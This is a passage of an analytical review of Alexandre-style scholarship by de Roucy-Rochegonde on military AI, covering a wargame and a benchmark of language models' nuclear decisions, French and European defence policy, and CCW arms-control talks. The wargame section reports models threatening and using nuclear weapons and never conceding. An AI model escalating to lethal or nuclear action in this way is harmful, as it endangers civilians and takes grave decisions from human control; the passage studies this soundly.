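| Strategic nuclear threats in 76% of games | Games that reached a threat against cities, or went higher | None on the number itself |
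| De-escalation after 18% of enemy strikes | Moves at or above "limited nuclear use" after which the opponent de-escalated | An appendix gives 14%, or 4 cases out of 28 |

Five cases out of 28 would be 18%, so the two versions of the last figure may differ by a single case. The 95% also makes nuclear use sound more frequent than it was. The 21 games contained 329 turns, or 658 moves. The appendix counts 28 moves at or above limited nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, about one move in nine.

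No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so "de-escalation" only meant less violence. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents caused it twice more after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that the machines treated nuclear weapons as a mere instrument, but Payne makes a partial exception for GPT-5.2, which kept trying to confine its strikes to military targets.

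The game's design encouraged escalation. Under the rules, a side that conceded while its opponent escalated lost territory, which decided the winner. In one scenario, players were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". The rules don't fully explain the escalation, since GPT-5.2 played itself for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But no humans played, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same instructions. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

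The experiment also did not test speed. Its deadlines were counted in turns rather than minutes, and a model completed its whole assessment before each move. The results therefore offer some evidence about the judgement of language models under pressure, but little evidence about de Roucy-Rochegonde's fear that machines will leave leaders no time to retreat.

A larger test produced different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying which country made the decision, and asked every question five times. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but threatened it in 8 to 22%. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to strike back, so they do not refute the earlier result, but they suggest that much of the escalation came from the contest and its rules. The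 answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked such a model once would not know how easily the advice could have been different. This is a better reason to worry about automation bias than a consistent preference for nuclear use would be.

### Distance, conscience and precision

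She argues that soldiers have a right to kill because everyone in combat accepts the risk of being killed, and she quotes Albert Camus: "A life is then paid for by another life." In her view, if one side sends robots, the risk is no longer equal, which removes a basis for that right and for virtues such as courage.

Distance may also weaken the conscience. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, has argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer". An operator who sees the enemy only through a machine finds the death less concrete, so killing becomes morally easier and more likely. Autonomous weapons would add emotional distance to physical distance, since a machine could select the moment and the victim without any person feeling the burden of either choice.

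De Roucy-Rochegonde explains the wider danger with the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" between what technology lets people do and their limited capacity for moderation and responsibility. An officer who approves three hundred strikes can imagine what one death means to a family, but cannot imagine it three hundred times over. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde add that, according to Anders, people can take small precautions against a particular danger but cannot grasp technology as a whole, so efficiency displaces their other values.

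These arguments are stronger as warnings than as proof of something new. Bomber crews and drone pilots had already upset the equality of risk, as her own history of fighting at a distance implies. A drone camera can also show an operator far more of the victim than a gunner ever saw.

Defenders of military AI draw the opposite conclusion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines, which feel neither fear nor anger, could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. AI can help a weapon hit the point it is aimed at, as it did in the killing of Fakhrizadeh, but that point may be the wrong one. An accurate missile can hit a school that was mislabelled as a military target. Precision also makes more attacks feasible. If a system halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army make four times as many strikes, the total would double. That fits the view of Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde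 that AI made the wars in Ukraine and Gaza no cleaner, but they do not estimate how many civilians would have died without the software. The two wars show only that precision can fail to protect civilians.

### Do changed fighters make a different kind of war?

Her main argument is that war is an act of human will, so AI transforms its nature by transforming the people who wage it. In her view, AI erodes their judgement, spreads responsibility thinly and reduces their will to approving what a system proposes. She calls this a metamorphosis, "perhaps for the first time" in human history. She supports the word with its Greek roots, which suggest going beyond a form, but etymology can't show whether the change has happened.

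Her definition of war's nature gives reasons to doubt that AI changes it. AI has not removed violence from war, and leaders still choose war for political ends, as she acknowledges in the case for continuity. Friction also persists, as the Minab strike showed. AI mainly affects one of Clausewitz's three elements, the commander's "free activity of the soul", which shrinks when an officer only confirms a list. Her evidence for this comes from the choice of targets.

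Mass conscription raises a further problem. It changed who fought and why, yet she includes it among the revolutions that, on the continuity view, left war's nature intact. If a change in the fighters is enough to change war's nature, AI is not the first cause of such a change. Otherwise, she needs to explain what is different about AI.

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, reaches a more cautious conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). According to Kaushik Roy, who reviewed the book in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, King expects AI to change the character of war drastically but humans to remain in control. Computers find connections in large amounts of data, but people must judge what those connections mean and what political effects a strike would have. King agrees with de Roucy-Rochegonde about the companies, arguing that the technology gives power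 to the "tech princes" of Silicon Valley rather than to machines.

He disagrees with her about speed. He argues that AI-assisted surveillance has made the battlefield so visible that even small units can move only after a long fight to destroy the enemy's sensors. The result at Bakhmut was slow attrition that recalled Verdun. Both can be right, because faster targeting can slow the war by making it more dangerous for armies to move.

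De Roucy-Rochegonde could best answer that earlier inventions changed how people carried out decisions, whereas AI influences the decisions themselves. If leaders came to approve wars the way some officers approved Lavender's names, politics would no longer direct violence, and war's nature would have changed even by Clausewitz's standard. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although language models may still shape the options their leaders see. De Roucy-Rochegonde's evidence from actual wars concerns how armies choose targets, and so far it shows a change in war's character.

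## What does she want France, Europe and the UN to do?

De Roucy-Rochegonde wants French forces to adopt AI quickly, European firms to supply it, and states to agree on binding rules for its use. She has made these recommendations in separate texts for different readers, and some of them are in tension with each other.

### France: a narrow refusal and a race to follow

France refuses to build LAWS but accepts SALIA, weapons with autonomous functions under human control. Florence Parly announced the refusal in 2019, and the defence ministry's ethics committee, a body of eighteen civilians and officers, gave reasons for it in 2021. According to SD Québec's *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021), the committee thought LAWS would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must freely control its armed forces, offer no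 assurance of complying with international humanitarian law, and violate military ethics. Better technology could weaken only the objection based on humanitarian law, because even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still take a decision away from the chain of command.

The French refusal is narrower than it seems. In *Deus ex machina*, de Roucy-Rochegonde describes the committee's opinion as condemning weapons that can change their own rules on lethal force, beyond the framework people first gave them. The drones in the reported Ukrainian test count as autonomous by her loop test, but they followed one fixed rule throughout, so a government could argue that the refusal does not cover them. EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, the student report that would keep the ban on SALA, warns that armies could also get round it by accepting autonomous defences and then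 gradually coming to accept autonomous attack.

Within these limits, she advised France in 2022 to hurry. She thought it could not rival American or Chinese companies in deep learning, so it should become the best "fast follower", the country quickest to put autonomous functions into its weapons after the United States, China and Russia. French forces had already been late to adopt aerial drones. In 2019 the navy had fifty, all still experimental, and its head, Admiral Christophe Prazuck, expected it to have about 1,200 by 2030.

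She proposed action in four areas, beginning with research. France's four interdisciplinary AI institutes had funded no defence projects through their calls for proposals. She wanted the armed forces to help choose research topics, and the state to support promising firms that foreign groups might otherwise buy. One such firm was Shark Robotics, whose Colossus robot helped fight the fire at Notre-Dame.

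On doctrine and training, she worried most that operators who rely on a system lose the skill to notice a fault and take over. She suggested weapons with adjustable levels of autonomy, and a doctrine that defines how much human control is enough. Her third aim was to build trust in the machines among soldiers and the public, through secure communications, respect for the red lines and software that can explain its results. Her fourth was to develop a European industry, because no single country has enough data to train competitive systems. Much of the data from French operations is also classified, so manufacturers are not allowed to use it.

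The aim of building trust looks riskier after Gaza, where, by her own later account, officers trusted Lavender too much. She already saw this risk in 2022, when she warned that people who do not understand a system may rely on it too much. An army that tries to increase trust in a system needs to know how often the system fails, or it may create the automation bias she fears. She also wanted to drop the word "lethal" because, she said, armies mostly intended to use these weapons against equipment. That argument is weaker now that autonomous drones have reportedly been used against Russian soldiers.

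Pendragon, the robotic combat unit that France plans for 2027, will test the strategy. It would come more than a year after Ukraine's reported machine-only assault. France will have to decide in its doctrine how many of the unit's machines one person can meaningfully supervise.

### Europe: expensive weapons, cheap weapons and the companies that make them

By 2026 her industrial advice had become more detailed. *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) argues that Europe has to combine "decision" weapons with "attrition" weapons. Decision weapons are expensive systems, such as fighter jets, that deliver a decisive blow; the term does not refer to software that makes decisions. Attrition weapons are cheap, numerous and quick to replace. They saturate the battlefield and hold ground until an army can use its best equipment effectively.

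To fight a war of attrition, Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025 for more than $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each. At that price, an army can use drones like ammunition. Traditional manufacturers are badly placed to supply these drones because they wait for a signed contract before starting work. DefTech companies develop products with their own or investors' money and expect contracts to follow.

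Large manufacturers and start-ups distrust each other. The manufacturers fear that start-ups will take too much of the profit, and they rarely invest in new technology before a public contract covers the risk. Some develop AI in-house, as Thales does with its cortAIx unit. Others buy a start-up, as Safran did with Preligens, which spreads the technology but puts fewer companies in control of it. The remaining start-ups work outside the established industry and often cannot afford to mass-produce a successful prototype.

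Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde want governments to organise a division of labour in which large firms handle integration, certification and production while start-ups contribute speed and new ideas. They propose seven initiatives:

- a varied group of companies, with standard contract clauses on intellectual property, liability and revenue;
- open "plug-and-fight" standards, so that an army can connect products from different suppliers;
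- public money for prototypes and factories before any order;
- a shared and secure pool of military data;
- a short list of critical technologies, with quarterly reviews and quick decisions to stop what fails;
- European investment funds that pay for production as well as research;
- small procurement teams with the power to decide, and faster testing.

The memo explains persuasively why European start-ups stall, but it gives no budget for its proposals. Its proposed standards would require traceability and compliance tests, but none of the seven initiatives sets a minimum for human supervision. Large numbers of cheap drones make supervision harder, because an army that buys millions of them needs either a great many pilots or software that does more of the pilots' work. Papaemmanuel also sits on the board of Defense Angels, a network of investors in defence start-ups, so he has an interest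 in how much money they receive.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a state relies on a supplier it does not control. The February 2026 memo mentions Anthropic only as one of four AI companies with large Pentagon contracts. By September, de Roucy-Rochegonde was using it as her example of a company that limits what a state can do. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

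She presents this as a problem of sovereignty, and it would be worse for Europe. Washington could retaliate against an American company, but a European ministry that depended on the same company would have far less leverage. The case also complicates her argument, because Anthropic was insisting on a limit close to France's own policy. Without a treaty, a supplier's terms may be one of the few outside restraints on an army, though a weak one, since the supplier can change them and a competitor can offer the same service without them.

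### Geneva: what one state can block

De Roucy-Rochegonde wants international rules because of legal doubts that go back to her early work. In the subtitle of her 2020 paper, she asked whether killer robots are compatible with international humanitarian law. In her 2022 study, she names the principles at stake. Under distinction, a weapon would have to recognise that a fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a target. Proportionality would require it to judge how much a target matters at that moment. Precaution may mean calling off an attack when a child appears. She also raises concerns about the right to life and human dignity. Better sensors might help with distinction, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to decide on a death at all.

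A coalition of NGOs, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began the international debate in 2012. The Human Rights Council took it up, and the members of the CCW did the same in 2013 on France's initiative. In 2016 they agreed to create a group of governmental experts, whose mandate they renewed in 2023. By 2025 de Roucy-Rochegonde judged that the effort had reached an "impasse".

She blames the failure partly on science fiction. She argues that delegations never developed a shared view of the risks because fears of machines turning on their inventors distracted them. In June 2021, for instance, many media outlets reported that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had decided on their own to attack troops in Libya. The UN report behind the story gave no grounds for thinking that the drones had acted without human intervention, or even that they had killed anyone.

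The CCW's consensus rule is a more basic obstacle, because a single state can block any proposal. The rule also covers procedural matters, so a state can delay the talks without arguing against a treaty. On 16 November 2026, the first day of the CCW's review conference, Russia held up the proceedings by disputing the rights of observers, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two days later, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the conference that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

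Most states wanted to go further than the conference did. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members, enough to open negotiations under a two-thirds rule. Instead, the conference decided on 20 November that the experts would continue drafting until 2028. It did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, and it left the experts to recommend whether their text should be binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

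States that are tired of waiting can turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. These resolutions are not binding, but they can start negotiations elsewhere. De Roucy-Rochegonde points to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which campaigners won despite reluctant governments and lobbying by arms companies. States negotiated both outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The same route could produce a strong treaty on autonomous weapons fairly quickly, but probably without the countries she considers the leaders in the field.

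### A ban, or rules for use?

De Roucy-Rochegonde's position has changed. In 2022 she supported France's "median position" at the CCW, a political declaration that might take the form of a code of conduct. Her model was the Montreux Document on private military companies, which restates existing law without adding obligations. In 2025 she wrote that an international agreement prohibiting some military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, "could provide essential safeguards".

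Supporters of a ban want to go further and act before the weapons spread. Human Rights Watch bases its case on the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. The organization argues that weapons which select and attack targets without meaningful human control would violate both, so states should ban their development, production and use. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, objects to treating legal limits as obstacles in a technological race. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she contrasts the view that states should reinterpret inconvenient norms with the view that security depends first on respect for law and its moral foundations.

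Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar of war and ethics, is on the realist side. He thinks the robotisation of armies is widespread and inevitable, and expects autonomous weapons to cut costs, speed up decisions, rely less on communications and keep soldiers out of danger. Like Arkin, he thinks they might even respect the laws of war better than people do. In the French version of *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer concludes that autonomous weapons raise much the same problems as other weapons, so states should regulate them rather than ban them in advance. In *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) he treats the ethics of weapons as part of the ethics of war, whose rules already prohibit some weapons and limit the use of others.

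His argument is strongest on enforcement. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a supervised drone and an unsupervised one may be a software setting that an army can change in minutes. Rules on use, backed by records of each attack, would be easier to check afterwards. His claim that the problems are familiar is less convincing. A soldier with a rifle chooses whom to shoot, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack. A ban could also be useful without perfect inspection, because it would make open sales and deployment politically damaging. A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning weapons that nobody can stop and regulating the rest.

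### A world body for AI

De Roucy-Rochegonde's broadest policy work, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (February 2025), is a study of global AI governance with only a few pages on weapons. She wrote it just before the AI summit in Paris, when seven countries took part in every major international initiative on AI and 119 took part in none. Governments could choose the forum with the weakest rules. The study compares three institutions that people have proposed as models for a world AI body.

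| Model | What it would do for AI | What she finds lacking |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva | Run a public research centre with about 100,000 AI processors and publish all results | Oversight and verification |
| IAEA, the UN-backed nuclear agency | Promote peaceful uses and watch for dangerous ones | A binding treaty to enforce |
| IPCC, the UN's climate science panel | Compile research and present policy options | Any route to binding rules |

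She finds the International Atomic Energy Agency the most instructive comparison. States founded it in 1957, but it could not monitor their weapons programmes effectively until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. She concludes that governments should agree on rules before they create an agency to enforce them. She also sees limits to the comparison, because governments control most nuclear technology, whereas a few companies control the most capable AI and actively sell it. AI is also much cheaper to produce and spread than enriched uranium.

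She proposes a coordinating body that would harmonise existing initiatives and assign responsibilities among them. She wants it backed by binding commitments, compliance checks and sanctions. Principles such as "robustness" would also need technical definitions, and she warns that companies have great influence over the committees that write these definitions. In 2022, employees of the Chinese company Huawei led the Irish and Austrian delegations to the international committee on AI standards, and Microsoft employees led the British and German ones.

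She calls for an "AI Paris Agreement", but the Paris climate agreement is a poor model for what she wants because its compliance system is explicitly non-punitive. She may also underrate the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992, so a scientific body without power to give orders can still lead to a treaty.

The study's main gap is its treatment of military AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that separate talks on civilian and military AI make "little sense", because people can misuse civilian applications. Yet she offers the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which excludes national defence, as a model for the world. The EU's AI Act leaves military uses to governments, and she notes that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI also excludes defence. The body she proposes would therefore need powers that none of these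 texts provides, and she does not explain how it would relate to the CCW.

The Paris summit did not bring the breakthrough she hoped for. About sixty countries signed a non-binding statement, but the United States and Britain refused. France and about two dozen other states also signed a voluntary declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, again produced a voluntary declaration. The UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. But the panel resembles the one on climate, a model she finds insufficient, and it covers only civilian AI.

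### Can a country hurry and still hold back?

Calls for faster adoption and for regulation are compatible in principle. France can buy SALIA, refuse LAWS and negotiate a ban on them, much as nuclear powers have signed treaties limiting their own arsenals. It may also have more influence in negotiations if it has the technology and still accepts limits on it. FMES describes the aim as respecting the values of Western democracies without naively letting competitors take a potentially decisive lead.

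But de Roucy-Rochegonde treats the argument from competition differently in different fields. In *L'Intelligence artificielle*, her short Ifri article on AI governance, she writes that France defended innovation during the AI Act negotiations to protect the growth of the French company Mistral AI. In her 2025 study she calls the claim that regulation stifles innovation and weakens Western states "unproven". In 2022, however, she had worried that rules on autonomous weapons would inhibit research. Falling behind may matter more in war than in commerce, but she would need to argue this and specify which weapons rules would inhibit research.

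She observed in 2025 that states often use a new technology long before they agree on rules for it, and that using it changes what they consider appropriate. If that is right, the drones and software that armies buy before 2028 will influence the text the CCW's experts write. France could use this to its advantage by fielding weapons with strict human control and publishing how that control works. The same process could also make approvals that take twenty seconds seem normal.

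Her fast-follower strategy, which relies on copying what works, is hardest to apply if one of the leaders crosses France's red line. If Russia deployed drones that hunted without supervision and they proved effective, France would have to accept a military disadvantage, find a defence that kept people in control, or abandon its refusal to use such weapons. In 2022 she called respect for the red line "imperative", but she also urged France to avoid being strategically outclassed, and she did not say which should take priority.
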